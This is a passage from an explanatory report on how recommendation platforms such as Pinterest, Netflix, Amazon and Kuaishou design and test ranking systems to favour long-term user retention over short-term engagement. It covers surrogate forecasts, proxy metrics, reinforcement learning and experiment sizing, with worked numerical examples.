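| No limit (only the present counts) | 64% | 83% |

A monopoly with these numbers shows niche content when it is only 64% sure, which means accepting a 59% chance that the user will like it instead of 70%. It can do this because the user has nowhere else to go. When there are two platforms, a user who doesn't want to be experimented on switches to the other one, and the first platform loses both the revenue and the information. Each competitor therefore has to act exactly as patient as the user, however patient it is itself. If users care only about the present, a competitor does best by being myopic. If users are more patient than the firms, competition makes the recommenders look further ahead than a monopoly would.

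Cao and colleagues then asked whether competing firms would pay for a forward-looking recommender. They simulated two firms whose users are much less patient than the firms, with a discount rate of 1 for users and 0.01 for firms. Each firm earns 2.99 (in the model's units) if both are myopic and 3.57 if both look ahead, before subtracting the cost of the recommender. If only one looks ahead, it earns 5.87 and its rival earns 0.97.

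Suppose the system costs 2. If its rival is myopic, a firm earns 5.87 − 2 = 3.87 by building the system and 2.99 by not building it. If its rival already has one, the firm earns 3.57 − 2 = 1.57 by building it and 0.97 by not building it. Both firms therefore build it and earn 1.57 each, when they could have earned 2.99 each if neither had built it. This prisoner's dilemma would push firms towards longer horizons even if the industry lost money by it. The push weakens as users become less patient. At a user discount rate of 1,000, a firm that looks ahead while its rival does not earns only 3.79, so neither would pay 2 for the system.

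When two competing platforms both look ahead, users are always better off than when both are myopic. Under a monopoly, a forward-looking recommender can leave impatient users worse off, because it shows them more experimental recommendations than they would choose.

The results depend heavily on the model's assumptions about users. Users switch platforms instantly and without penalty, can see what each platform is about to offer, and have tastes that never change. People who habitually open one app don't behave like this. Their habits would probably give each platform some of a monopoly's freedom to experiment, and would also give it a reason to build those habits, an incentive the model leaves out. Cao and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier model in which each user visits only briefly and competing firms both choose myopic algorithms.

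The model predicts that TikTok would have started to recommend more mainstream content when Facebook, Instagram and YouTube began to compete with it in short videos, provided its users are less patient than the platform. This could be tested, but the paper offers no data on whether it happened. The claim that competition lengthens horizons is therefore an inference, and under the theory competition could also shorten them.

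### Advertising and subscriptions

There is some logic to the common view that advertising makes platforms short-sighted and subscriptions make them patient. Suppose a service loses 5% of its users each month, and a change makes people watch 10% more but raises the monthly loss to 5.5%. The average stay falls from 20 months to about 18. If revenue comes from advertisements and rises in line with viewing, the service breaks even, because the extra 10% per month offsets the shorter stay. If users pay a fixed monthly fee, the extra viewing earns nothing and the service loses 9% of its revenue from each user.

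An advertising-funded service that tests the change for two weeks will also see the gain before the loss, because revenue rises from the first day while the difference in how many users leave is still tiny. A subscription service gets no such gain in revenue, so it lacks this incentive to make the change.

Subscriptions give a firm more reason to care about next year, but the firm also learns less from a short test. If customers decide every 30 days whether to renew, many will not face that decision before a two-week test ends. Sigerson and colleagues note that this makes retention hard to measure in experiments of ordinary length. The service then has to judge by something it can measure sooner, such as viewing, which an advertising-funded service already uses.

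The published experiments don't fit the common view well either. Google, Facebook, Pinterest and Pandora all earn money from advertising, and all have run unusually long tests. Researchers at Netflix, which built its business on subscriptions, concluded that two-week tests were probably a better use of its capacity than two-month ones. These few cases, which companies chose to publish, can't settle which business model produces longer horizons, but they do show that a firm that sells advertising can look a year ahead. Google's work on ads blindness suggests one reason it might, since a search engine can lose advertising revenue if its users learn to ignore the ads.

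Firms that sell subscriptions can also be tempted by short-term gains. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (2016) uses a price rise as its example of a change whose early results can mislead. Revenue goes up as soon as customers pay the new price, but those who decide the service is no longer worth it may take months to cancel.

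## How a longer horizon is built into a recommender

A company that cares about use of its platform six months from now can't wait six months to judge every ranking change, and a ranking model can't learn from visits that haven't happened yet. The least direct way to deal with this delay is to change how staff choose between versions of the model, without changing the model itself. More direct methods change what the model learns to predict, or train it on the later visits once they happen.

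### Forecasting the long-run result of a test

The simplest forecast is an autosurrogate, which is the short-run effect on the metric the platform cares about in the long run, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. If a change raises daily active users by 0.1% in its first week, and such effects have usually doubled by the sixth month, the forecast is 0.2%. Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues wrote up said autosurrogates are often hard to beat, though they were mostly thinking of making the right launch decision, which is easier than estimating the size of the effect accurately.

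Some metrics have no useful short-run version. A two-week test can't show how many people will use a service at least once a month, and many of a travel site's customers won't book anything during the test. In these cases, the platform needs other early signs of the outcome.

A surrogate index turns several early signs into one forecast. Analysts take past users whose long-run outcomes they already know, and fit a model that predicts those outcomes from early behaviour. When a new test ends, they apply the model to everyone in it and compare the average predictions for the two groups. With two proxy metrics and a linear model, this gives

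forecast effect = b₁ × (effect on proxy 1) + b₂ × (effect on proxy 2)

where each b is the predicted change in the long-run outcome for one extra unit of that proxy.

Suppose the outcome is the number of days a person uses the service in month six. In past data, each extra day of use in the first week was associated with 2 more days in month six, and each abandoned view (a post opened and closed within seconds) with 0.15 fewer. A new ranking formula adds 0.03 days of first-week use per person, but also 0.5 abandoned views per person. The index forecasts an effect of 2 × 0.03 − 0.15 × 0.5 = −0.015 days, a small loss. An autosurrogate would have used only the 0.03-day increase in first-week use and forecast a gain.

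For the forecast to be right on average, the change must affect month six only through the proxies. In *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023), the condition is that once we know a person's early behaviour, also knowing which group they were in does not help predict their long-run outcome. If the new formula also made people trust the service less, without changing first-week visits or abandoned views, the index would miss the loss.

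The weights must also reflect the proxies' causal effect on long-term use. People with plenty of free time use a service more in both the first week and the sixth month, so a weight fitted to ordinary user data will probably overstate the benefit of an extra first-week visit. The relationship must also hold for the new change, which is doubtful if the analysts learned it from changes to notifications and now apply it to ranking.

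The long-term effect of a ranking change is also hard to forecast because the change stays in place after the test and keeps affecting people. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* therefore bases its forecast on which version people receive over time, as well as on their attributes and short-run metrics.

### Learning the weights from past experiments

Past experiments can avoid the free-time problem. Random assignment gives both groups about the same amount of free time, so free time can't explain a large difference between them. If a platform has run many experiments long enough to measure the long-run outcome, it can plot each one as a point, with the effect on the proxy on one axis and the effect on the outcome on the other. The slope of a line fitted to the points is the weight.

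Fitting this line in the usual way gives the wrong slope when the effects are small, as Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024) show in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*. Random assignment never balances two groups perfectly. If one group happens to get a few more keen users, its proxy and its long-run outcome will both look better, even if the change did nothing. With a single proxy, the fitted slope is close to

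(true covariance + noise covariance) ÷ (true variance + noise variance)

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and the noise terms come from chance differences between the experimental groups. Suppose the true effects on the proxy have a variance of 1 and a covariance with the outcome of 0.5, so the true slope is 0.5. If noise adds 1 to the variance and 1.5 to the covariance, the fitted slope is 2 ÷ 2 = 1, twice the true slope. Running more experiments of the same size would only make the platform more confident in the wrong slope. Making each experiment four times as large would cut the noise terms to a quarter and lower the fitted slope to 0.7.

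Bibaut and colleagues propose corrections including a jackknife, which pairs each person's behaviour with an average for the experiment that leaves that person out. This prevents chance variation in one person's behaviour from appearing on both sides of the calculation. Netflix has used their methods to build a linear surrogate index. Day and colleagues at Meta published a case study in 2026 that, according to Sigerson and colleagues, uses past experiments to train a model that predicts long-run changes in new ones. Day and colleagues regularise the model by limiting its weights so that it doesn't fit the noise.

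These corrections don't help a platform with too few experiments. An index with ten proxies needs at least ten long-run experiments if experiments are its only source of evidence, and few platforms have a large and representative collection. Such a platform can instead fit the index to ordinary user data and accept some bias. Two organisations at the workshop had done this and reported that changes that scored well on their index also tended to do well in the long run.

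### Combining a proxy with the real metric

Sometimes a platform can observe the metric it cares about, but the measurement is noisy. A streaming service knows which subscribers have left by the end of a test, but a change to its recommendations usually moves that number too little to detect. A proxy such as clicks is more sensitive, but *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) found that the more sensitive a proxy is in the short term, the less it tends to reflect changes in the long-term target.

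Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes judging a test by a weighted average:

blend = a × (effect on the proxy) + (1 − a) × (effect on the target)

The best value of a is high in small tests, where the estimate for the target is mostly noise, and falls towards zero as the test grows. It is also higher if the true effects on the two metrics have been closely correlated in past experiments.

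Chou estimated the weights from 15 Netflix tests, with clicks as the proxy and plays as the target. Relative to their noise, clicks were about six times as sensitive as plays. At the median group size of 5 million people, the best blend put 52% of the weight on clicks and the rest on plays. Below about 2 million people, all the weight went on clicks, and at 25 million, about 90% went on plays.

The same measured effects can therefore lead to different decisions depending on the size of the test. If a change raised clicks by 1 unit and lowered plays by 0.5, the blend would be 0.28 with 5 million people per group and −0.35 with 25 million. In Chou's calculations, the blend gave a better expected result than either metric alone at every test size in the data. However, a play comes just one step after a click, and the tests observed both, so this application helps more with a noisy target than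 with a distant one.

### Extending the trend

Another kind of forecast starts from how the effect changes during the test. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues at Huawei, 2026) tracks this by comparing people who have had the change for different lengths of time. People enter a test on different days, so after two weeks some have had the change for fourteen days and others for one. The method fits an exponential curve to the effect over time and takes the level where the curve settles as the long-run effect. It also fits curves to the share of people who remain in each group, and combines these with the effect curve to forecast the total value users will produce before they leave.

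The share of users who remain matters because an average over active users leaves out people who have left. Simionato and colleagues simulated a streaming service that puts advertisements between streams. Clicks on advertisements per active user rose by 0.32 in the first week, and the estimated long-run effect was almost zero (0.02). But the forecast value of the remaining clicks fell by 0.70 because the advertisements drove people away. A team that looked only at the effect per active user, whether in the first week or the long run, could have launched the change. The researchers built both the departures and the exponential fading into the simulation, so the result shows that the method can recover such a pattern but is little evidence of how often the pattern occurs in real services.

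These forecasts help staff decide which version to keep, and a platform can also use them to decide what to show each person. *Targeting for Long-Term Outcomes* fills in missing long-run outcomes with predictions, then uses these predictions to learn which intervention to give each person.

### Training on early signs of return

Pinterest's 2026 system builds a similar idea into its ranking model. Wang and colleagues looked for behaviour that tends to come before sustained use, then trained the model to predict that behaviour.

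They first tried to predict from a single day's activity which of the occasional users described earlier would become regular users. They combined 174 measures, such as saves, clicks and searches, into about 1,000 candidates. A good candidate had to predict later visits, be visible during the session or soon after it, and remain useful when the model already had the related measures.

Someone who scrolls past more images will also click on more of them, so the team divided each count by the number of images seen and compared the result with the user's own recent median. Clicking and dipping into many topics had looked like good signs when the team compared raw activity with the user's past, but after the adjustment they predicted less sustained use. Saving images, following one image to others like it, and exploring several topics in depth remained good signs.

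The team used a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to rank the candidates. Given one person who became a regular user and one who did not, the model identified the regular user about 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It is accurate enough to suggest which behaviours are worth testing, but it predicts individual outcomes poorly.

Two further analyses connected these behaviours to return visits. People who had just opened and saved an image from the home feed went on to view a feed an average of 7.8 times before leaving, compared with 4.5 times for people who had only reached the home feed. People whose sessions lasted more than five minutes typically came back about 2.2 hours sooner than the others. Both findings are only correlations.

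### Pinterest's rewards and final score

The team turned its findings into three rewards. The reward for deeper sessions is the discounted sum of saves, downloads and screenshots described earlier. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a value of 1 for each action, a save at the next step and a download three steps after that would give a reward of 1 + 0.9³ ≈ 1.73.

A penalty applies when someone opens an image, leaves it almost at once and does nothing valuable afterwards. People abandon images about as often as they save them, so these exits give the model far more examples than reports and other rarer complaints would.

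The third reward is for new interests. The software groups the images a person has engaged with into clusters, and counts an image as new if it isn't very similar to any cluster. When someone engages with a new image, that example gets double weight in training. This comes closer than the other rewards to training the system to change its users, since it favours images that draw people beyond their established interests.

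The deeper-session reward and the penalty enter the final score as weighted predictions, just as clicks and likes do. The example below uses invented numbers.

| | Save | Deeper session | Abandoned view | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 0.2 | −0.5 | |
| Image A, prediction | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Image B, prediction | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

Image A would rank higher on saves alone, but image B has the higher score. The ranking model still only predicts what usually follows each image within a session; it doesn't plan. The weights determine how much those predictions count, and Pinterest searches for the weights separately from training.

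### What happened in Pinterest's tests

The home feed tests used 1.5% of Pinterest's traffic and lasted three to four weeks. In the table, an active session is one with at least one action, such as a save, search or click.

| Reward | Active sessions | Total time spent | Other result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper sessions | +0.36% | +0.10% | Weekly active users up 0.1% |
| Abandoned views, second version | +0.16% | +0.35% | Sessions without such an action down 0.40% |
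| New interests | +0.10% | +0.15% | Share of weekly users with two or more interests up 0.18% |

The first version of the penalty, which used a one-second threshold for everyone, reduced retention among less active users, partly because they decide faster. The chance of a later save or click rises sharply once regular users have looked at an image for about a second, but for less active users it rises sharply at about half a second, so the penalty was discouraging images that they were about to act on. The change also moved people from the home feed into related images and reduced their engagement elsewhere in the app.

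The team had compared seven versions of the penalty on past data before the launch but did not find the problem. The second version had the lower threshold for less active users. In its month-long test, the trends in daily and weekly active users were positive for both groups, and people hid and reported fewer images.

Pinterest then added the deeper-session reward to other parts of the app. Weekly active users rose by about 0.11% with the change to notification ranking, and active sessions rose by 0.15% with the change to related-image ranking. These gains are good evidence that rewarding early signs can make people visit slightly more often over a month, but they don't show whether the extra visits continue for a year.

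Pinterest has also made its horizon easier to change. It originally calculated each reward in advance, so testing a new definition took about three weeks. It now stores each user's actions in order and calculates the reward during training, so a new definition takes about two days to set up. The same records could support rewards that cover several days or count return visits.

### A retention boost on a job platform

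A platform can act on an early sign without retraining its model. Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026), in *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*, tested this on Wantedly Visit, a Japanese service that recommends job seekers to recruiters. The existing system ranked job seekers by the probability that the recruiter would send them a message, called a scout, and that they would reply. This ranking maximises the expected number of matches.

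This concentrated attention on people who were already popular. In the company's data, people with very few recent matches were much more likely to leave, while further matches made little difference to people who already had several. If the relationship is causal, moving one match from a popular candidate to a neglected one would keep the total number of matches the same and improve retention.

The new policy raised the scores of people who had received fewer than three recent scouts, provided that they already had a reasonable chance of a match with the recruiter. The boost was

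β × γⁿ

where β sets its initial size, γ is a number below 1, and n is how often the person already appears near the top of recruiters' lists. (This γ has nothing to do with time.) With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.8, someone who never appears near the top would gain 0.1, and someone who appears five times would gain about 0.03. The shrinking boost keeps the policy from replacing one overexposed group with another.

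The experiment ran from 10 November to 8 December 2025, with about 3,000 recruiters in each group. Ute and colleagues counted job seekers as lost if they had been active in the previous four weeks but didn't log in during the test. The odds of losing a job seeker were 4.3% lower under the new policy, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.128). That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 10% lower odds to about 1% higher, so the new policy may have produced a useful improvement or none at all.

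The estimates were more favourable for people with fewer than three earlier scouts, whom the boost was meant to help, but none of these differences was statistically significant either. Matches were 5.4% higher under the new policy, also not a significant difference, and there was no sign that more companies left. The experiment found no clear harm from pursuing retention, though it may have been too small to detect any.

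The design probably also made the two policies harder to compare. Ute and colleagues assigned recruiters to the policies but measured whether job seekers stayed, and many job seekers appeared in the lists of recruiters from both groups. Among those who appeared to only one group, the odds were 5.2% lower, with even weaker statistical support (p = 0.223). They also didn't check whether the boost got people more scouts or matches. The policy might have failed to produce extra matches, or the matches might have had little effect on whether people stayed.

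### Passing value back from a later visit

Reinforcement learning can use the return visit itself as a reward. But it is hard to determine how much a recommendation on Monday evening contributed to a visit on Tuesday morning when many other recommendations came in between.

FeedRec, the 2019 system that Zou and colleagues developed with JD.com, uses a standard solution. It estimates a Q-value for each possible recommendation, which is the discounted total of the reward now and all later rewards. For the best possible policy, these values satisfy the Bellman equation:

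value of a recommendation = expected (reward now + γ × value of the best next recommendation)

The software therefore doesn't have to connect Monday's recommendation to Tuesday's visit directly. It only has to connect each recommendation to the next one.

Suppose someone sees three posts on Monday evening and returns 12 hours later. FeedRec's reward for returning is a constant divided by the time away. If the constant is 12 hours, this return gives a reward of 1, and a return after two days would give 0.25. All value estimates start at zero, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. On its first pass through this record, the software raises the value of the third post to 1, because the return came straight after it. On the second pass, the second post gets 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. On the third pass, the first post gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

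Now suppose a different first post gets more clicks but leads people to return after two days. If its expected clicks are worth 0.3, its total value is 0.3 + 0.81 × 0.25 = 0.50. The original post's expected clicks are worth only 0.1, but its total value is 0.1 + 0.81 = 0.91, so the system chooses the original. In practice, a neural network estimates these values from many users, because there are too many combinations of users and posts to keep a separate number for each.

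The method's weakness is that each estimate relies on another, so an error in the value of the third post passes back to the second and then to the first. Zou and colleagues note that learning can become unstable when a system combines this shortcut with a neural network and logs from an older recommender. The software could instead wait and add up the rewards that actually followed, but these totals vary so much between users that they are hard to learn from. Learning by trial and error on real users would annoy them. FeedRec therefore includes a second network that imitates users and supplies simulated reactions for training.

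In 2021, Mazoure and colleagues added a bonus to a bandit's reward. The bonus serves the same purpose as the second term in the Bellman equation, but the bandit doesn't have to learn the best long-run plan from scratch.

Kuaishou's 2023 system shows that a live service can pass value back across whole sessions if it applies the discount between sessions rather than between videos.

Pinterest faced the same problem in 2026 and chose not to rely on reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning needs a great deal of interaction data, has to choose among an enormous number of items, and depends on rewards that may suit the home feed but not search or notifications. Their rewards work with an ordinary prediction model. The drawback is that the model is rewarded for behaviour that has been associated with users returning in the past, whether or not the person comes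 back this time.

### Lengthening the window as data mature

A company that launches a service today and wants to optimise 60-day retention will have no complete examples for two months. It could recommend items at random until then, which wastes that time, or train on next-day retention and risk learning the wrong thing. *Progressive Horizon Learning* (Yi, Zumwalt and colleagues, 2023) describes a model developed at Amazon that starts with the short outcome and moves to longer ones as their data arrives.

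The model has a separate output for each of several periods, such as 1, 7, 14, 30 and 60 days. The outputs form a chain, so the 7-day prediction becomes an input to the 14-day prediction. This lets the model use early trends when it predicts later results.

During training, a mask switches off any outcome that hasn't happened yet. The total error is the sum, over all recommendations and periods, of

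weight × mask × prediction error

where the mask is 1 if the outcome is known and 0 otherwise. Ten days after launch, for example, a recommendation from day 2 can teach the model about 1-day and 7-day retention but has no effect on the 30-day output. The same recommendation will count again once its 30-day outcome arrives. New recommendations meanwhile keep the short-term outputs up to date, so the model doesn't have to rely entirely on behaviour that is a month or two old.

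The system then bases its recommendations on the output for the longest period that has enough known outcomes (Yi and colleagues give 10,000 as an example) and accurate predictions. With 5,000 recommendations a day, the 7-day period could reach 10,000 known outcomes in the second week after launch, and the 30-day period in the fifth. Designers usually fix a discount factor, but this horizon lengthens by itself as evidence accumulates.

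Yi and colleagues compared this model with several others in a 70-day simulation, where the aim was to keep customers for 30 days. Models that trained only on 30-day outcomes had to recommend at random for the first 31 days. Models that trained on 1-day outcomes could stop recommending at random after two days, but the 30-day models eventually overtook them. The progressive model also stopped after two days, and by about day 15 it was ahead of all the others, before any 30-day outcomes were available. So at least in this simulation, outcomes measured over a week or two were informative enough to improve on training with only 1-day or only 30-day outcomes.

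They also ran two tests with real customers. In a subscription service, the progressive model raised 30-day retention by 0.68% compared with the company's usual choices, while a bandit trained on a short-term proxy raised it by 0.21%. The standard error of each figure was 0.12 percentage points, so the gap between the two models is unlikely to be due to chance.

It is less clear how much of this gap came from the longer horizon, because the bandit was a simpler, linear model, while the progressive model was a deep neural network with a component that had already learned from other customer data. In a separate check, a network with this component predicted 60-day retention slightly better from 65,000 examples than a nearly identical network without it did from 650,000. To isolate the effect of the horizon, Amazon would have had to test the same network with only the short-term outcome.

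In the other test, the progressive model raised 28-day engagement by 4.1% over the company's usual choices. Choosing items at random raised it by 2.5%, so more than half of the gain required no prediction.

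## What keeps horizons short, and how far they have lengthened

Every way of lengthening a horizon needs evidence about whether people come back, which is slow to arrive, expensive to collect and easy to misread.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose a subscription service loses 5% of its users each month, and an engineer wants to know whether a new ranking formula lowers that figure. Chou gives the standard formula for the number of people needed in each group:

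n = (z + 0.84)² × 2 × variance ÷ effect²

Here z is 1.96 for a test at the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives it an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the chosen size. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone stays, the variance is the share who stay times the share who leave, which is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475.

| Monthly losses fall from 5% to | Effect in percentage points | People needed in each group |
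|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1 | 7,400 |
| 4.9% | 0.1 | 745,000 |
| 4.99% | 0.01 | 74 million |

The formula squares the effect, so detecting an effect one-tenth as large takes 100 times as many people. On a service with 100 million subscribers, the smallest effect in the table amounts to 10,000 subscribers a month, but detecting it would take more people than the service has. With 5 million people per group, the median in the Netflix tests that Chou analysed, the engineer could reliably detect effects no smaller than about 0.04 points.

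Most changes to recommendations affect retention very little, so teams use more sensitive measures. In the Netflix data, about 60% of the changes had a statistically significant effect on clicks, but only about 25% had one on plays.

A longer test needs fewer people because small monthly improvements accumulate. If the new formula keeps reducing losses for six months, the gap between the groups grows to more than four times the monthly effect, and the test needs about a fifth as many people as a one-month test. But each person is in the test for six times as long, so it uses slightly more of the platform's testing capacity.

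Zhang and colleagues argued for short tests because these would let Netflix run more experiments. Their two-week forecasts identified only 65% of the changes that passed at two months, so Netflix would need about 53% more experiments to get the same gains. Moving from two-month to two-week tests would allow up to four times as many. The argument depends on the assumptions that the extra ideas would be as good as the existing ones, that the gains add up, that extra tests cost little, and that little changes after two months.

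Short tests are therefore partly a choice. Bibaut and colleagues describe technology companies as "unable or unwilling" to precisely measure effects on retention and long-term revenue.

### Which item brought the user back

Even if a platform knows that someone returned, it has to work out which recommendation led them to return. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), a paper from Pinterest, describes histories that span several days and may include thousands of recommended items. The person may also have returned for an unrelated reason. If someone looks at kitchens on Monday and returns on Thursday for a birthday cake, the second visit is little evidence of how well the kitchen recommendations worked.

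The effect of a single item on retention is hard to measure. If replacing one post with another changes a user's chance of staying by 0.01 percentage points, then by the sample-size formula, measuring that difference on the service above would take 74 million showings of each post.

Pinterest responded by crediting items only for returns it could trace to them. If a user saves a shoe on day 1, looks at other things for several days and reopens the shoe from their own profile on day 6, only the shoe gets credit. The model then favours items that people are likely to save and revisit. Tracing returns this way makes the label much cleaner, but it ignores people who return because the feed was good in general. It may also credit the shoe for a visit the user would have made anyway.

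*Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* (2024) takes the opposite approach. It treats a user's return as a measure of the whole session and spreads the reward over every item in it. This uses every return, but how the credit is divided among the items then depends on the model.

### Testing a product that keeps changing

Suppose a team tests a new home page for a year. In March, other engineers replace the ranking model, and in June they redesign notifications. By December, the difference between users with the new page and users with the old one reflects how the page worked with both the earlier and later versions of those systems. The team wanted to know whether to keep the page alongside the current versions, which were not both in place until June.

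Freezing the rest of the product isn't practical. If the two groups' data is kept separate, a model that learns only from a small test group may differ from the one that would run after launch. Sigerson and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems of long experiments.

New users also join during the year, and they may react differently from those who were there at the start. Short tests have a related bias, because they can miss people who don't visit while the test is running. Someone who opens an app once a month has roughly an even chance of missing a two-week test, and such occasional users are often the ones a platform most wants to keep.

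### Forecasts with the wrong sign

Differences in free time can make a forecast from ordinary user data too optimistic, as described earlier. They can also make it predict a change in the wrong direction.

Suppose half of an app's users have plenty of free time. They open it five times in their first week, and 80% of them still use it six months later. The busy half open it twice, and 50% of them stay. An analyst comparing the two halves will find that each extra visit goes with a 10-point higher chance of staying. Now suppose a redesign nags users into an average of 0.1 extra visits each, and each of these visits lowers the chance of staying by 2 points. The analyst would forecast a 1-point rise in retention, but retention would fall by 0.2 points.

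Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023) call this the surrogate paradox in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates*. It can happen even in a randomised experiment where, as in the example, the change affects the later outcome only through the measured behaviour.

Sigerson and colleagues report that researchers tested several observational methods, including some with rich statistical controls, against the results of Pandora's 21-month advertising experiment. The observational estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. Such estimates can also look very precise, because their margins of error account for chance variation but not confounding.

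### Too few long experiments

Weights learned from past experiments avoid this confounding, but learning them requires a large archive of experiments. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) reports that Netflix chose a new proxy metric using 123 past tests, which it picked because they resembled the ones it planned to run. In *The Noise Is the Signal*, Provenzano (2026) could verify the size of three published archives, which held between 123 and 307 experiments.

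Provenzano, who works at the online fashion retailer Zalando, analysed an archive of 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies. Only about 10% of the variation in the measured effects on the company's main metric was real, and the rest was sampling error. A few experiments also dominated the comparison. For the median candidate, the archive provided about as much information as ten experiments.

With so little information, even a correct adjustment for noise can make the choice of proxy worse. In Provenzano's example, proxy A is better because its true covariance with the main metric is 1.0, while proxy B's is 0.8. Shared sampling error adds 1.0 to A and 0.4 to B, giving observed covariances of 2.0 and 1.2. Subtracting the error shrinks the gap from 0.8 to 0.2 without making either estimate less uncertain, so the company would need 16 times as many experiments to rank the two proxies as reliably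 as before the adjustment.

In simulations based on the archive, the uncorrected method put two proxies in the right order 82% of the time, compared with 64% for the most aggressive correction. Its advantage depends on the better proxies also sharing more error with the main metric, as they tended to in this archive. When Provenzano removed the shared error from the simulation, the uncorrected method's accuracy fell to 60%, and most corrected methods did better. The corrections developed at Netflix and elsewhere improve estimates of how strongly a given proxy is related to the outcome, but a platform can't assume they will help it choose a proxy.

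Teams usually stop obviously bad tests early, so the archive also contains more evidence about lasting gains than about lasting harms. Anyone who fits an index to it has to assume that a fall in the proxy is as informative about lasting effects as a rise.

### When a proxy becomes the target

One participant in the 2026 workshop gave an example of "metric gaming". Suppose that, in past experiments, changes that raised use on day 7 also tended to raise use on day 60. A team can then raise day-7 use by sending everyone a notification every seven days, and the forecast for day 60 will go up too.

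But the earlier changes may have raised both figures by making the app more useful, while the notification mainly affects when people open it. A weekly notification doesn't arrive on day 60, since 60 isn't a multiple of 7. The proxy predicted the outcome well until the team found a way to raise the proxy without raising the outcome.

A company that runs thousands of tests and keeps whatever raises day-7 use will gradually collect changes that raise it for bad reasons as well as good ones, even if nobody intends to. Spotify's *When Proxy Metrics Break* warns that the damage is hard to notice because the experiments keep showing positive results. To catch it, a platform has to keep running some long experiments after adopting the proxy.

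### Staff targets and managers' trust

An engineer whose performance review is in six months might be choosing between a thumbnail design that will raise clicks within a week and a quieter notification policy that may bring benefits in a year. The thumbnail is much safer for the engineer's career, even if everyone at the company agrees that the notification policy is more valuable.

Companies in many cases tie performance measures, and with them promotions and bonuses, to growth in engagement, according to *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre, based this commentary partly on conversations with platform designers. In a parallel from medicine, *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) cites research on cancer drugs which found that slow outcomes shifted effort towards treatments that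 researchers could evaluate sooner.

The Institute also reports that most platforms run no holdout longer than a business quarter. The 2024 industry workshop, however, described teams whose goals depend on holdouts of 6 to 12 months. The workshop may reflect practice at the largest companies, while the Institute also looked at small ones, where a large holdout takes up a big share of the users available for testing. Neither source gives a count that would establish how common longer holdouts are.

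A forecast could give the engineer with the notification policy some credit straight away, but only if managers believe it. Participants in the 2026 workshop said that decision-makers need to know why an index moved. If an index with forty components falls by 0.2% and nobody can explain why, managers will be reluctant to cancel a launch. They lose trust even faster when a forecast with a narrow margin of error turns out to be wrong. Many participants therefore preferred simple measures, such as the early effect on daily active users, even though these can miss harms that begin after the test.

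### Stated objectives from 2012 to 2026

Wang and colleagues write that recommender systems' objectives have moved from short-term behaviour towards long-term engagement and retention. The best-known examples fit this account. YouTube switched from clicks to watch time in 2012. JD.com's 2019 system rewarded quick returns to the app, and Kuaishou's 2023 system minimised the time between sessions. In late 2025, Alibaba's *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* gave 14-day and 30-day retention figures for Taobao's home page feed.

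However, companies were judging recommenders by retention long before most of these papers. *Optimizing things* (2014), an engineer's blog post that uses a film recommender as its example, describes how the author's team typically judges A/B tests by daily active users and "Day 2 retention". Since then, companies may have changed how long a period they measure and whether the model itself learns from later visits.

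The table shows the most delayed outcomes that some recent systems learned from or used to choose items. It includes *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026), which describes a system in Brazil for Kwai, Kuaishou's app outside China.

| Year | Platform | Latest outcome used by the system | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Kuaishou | Gaps between sessions, over about 20 sessions | Cai and colleagues |
| 2023 | Amazon | Retention after up to 60 days | Yi and colleagues |
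| 2025 | Pinterest search | Return to a saved item, possibly days later | *Save, Revisit, Retain* |
| 2025 | Taobao home page | Clicks and purchases | *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* |
| 2026 | Taobao video | Viewing of the same creator over seven days | Chen and colleagues |
| 2026 | Pinterest home feed | Actions later the same day | Wang and colleagues |
| 2026 | Kwai Brazil | Watch time and shares | *Multi-Decoder OneRec* |

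Horizons did not steadily lengthen after 2023 in these seven systems. The two longest horizons come from the oldest papers, and those of the newest systems range from immediate reactions to a week. However, seven systems are too few to establish a trend in either direction, especially since they do different jobs.

### Longer targets without longer training

The apparent trend toward longer horizons comes largely from what companies measure in their tests. Pinterest and Wantedly both tracked return visits for up to four weeks, but neither system used those visits to choose what to show.

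The gap is widest at Taobao. In the two-week test, 14-day retention rose by 0.04% and 30-day retention by 0.05%, while the click-through rate in the same feed rose by 1.50%. Two weeks is too short to observe 30-day retention, so that figure must come from later follow-up or an estimate. The formula that sets how much exposure the system's suggestions get maximises predicted revenue from clicks, subject to a minimum revenue from purchases. The report calls the purchase revenue "long-term commercial utility", although a purchase may follow a recommendation within minutes.

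Kwai's test lasted only seven days, and its main metric was usage time per device, which rose by 0.37%. The team also checked retention after one, three and seven days, which rose by 0.12% to 0.19%. The new version added components to find new videos and videos likely to raise watch time or sharing, but none to find videos likely to bring people back.

Ordinary tests don't seem to be getting longer either. Most lasted two weeks or less in the 2019 survey, a 2023 figure for companies that use outside testing services gives a median of one to three weeks, and the 2026 workshop's range was three days to three months. Some tests are much longer, such as Airbnb's experiments on pricing algorithms, which typically last four months. These figures cover different companies, so they can't establish a trend. Platforms seem to have extended the period they try to forecast much more than the period they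 observe.

### What companies choose to publish

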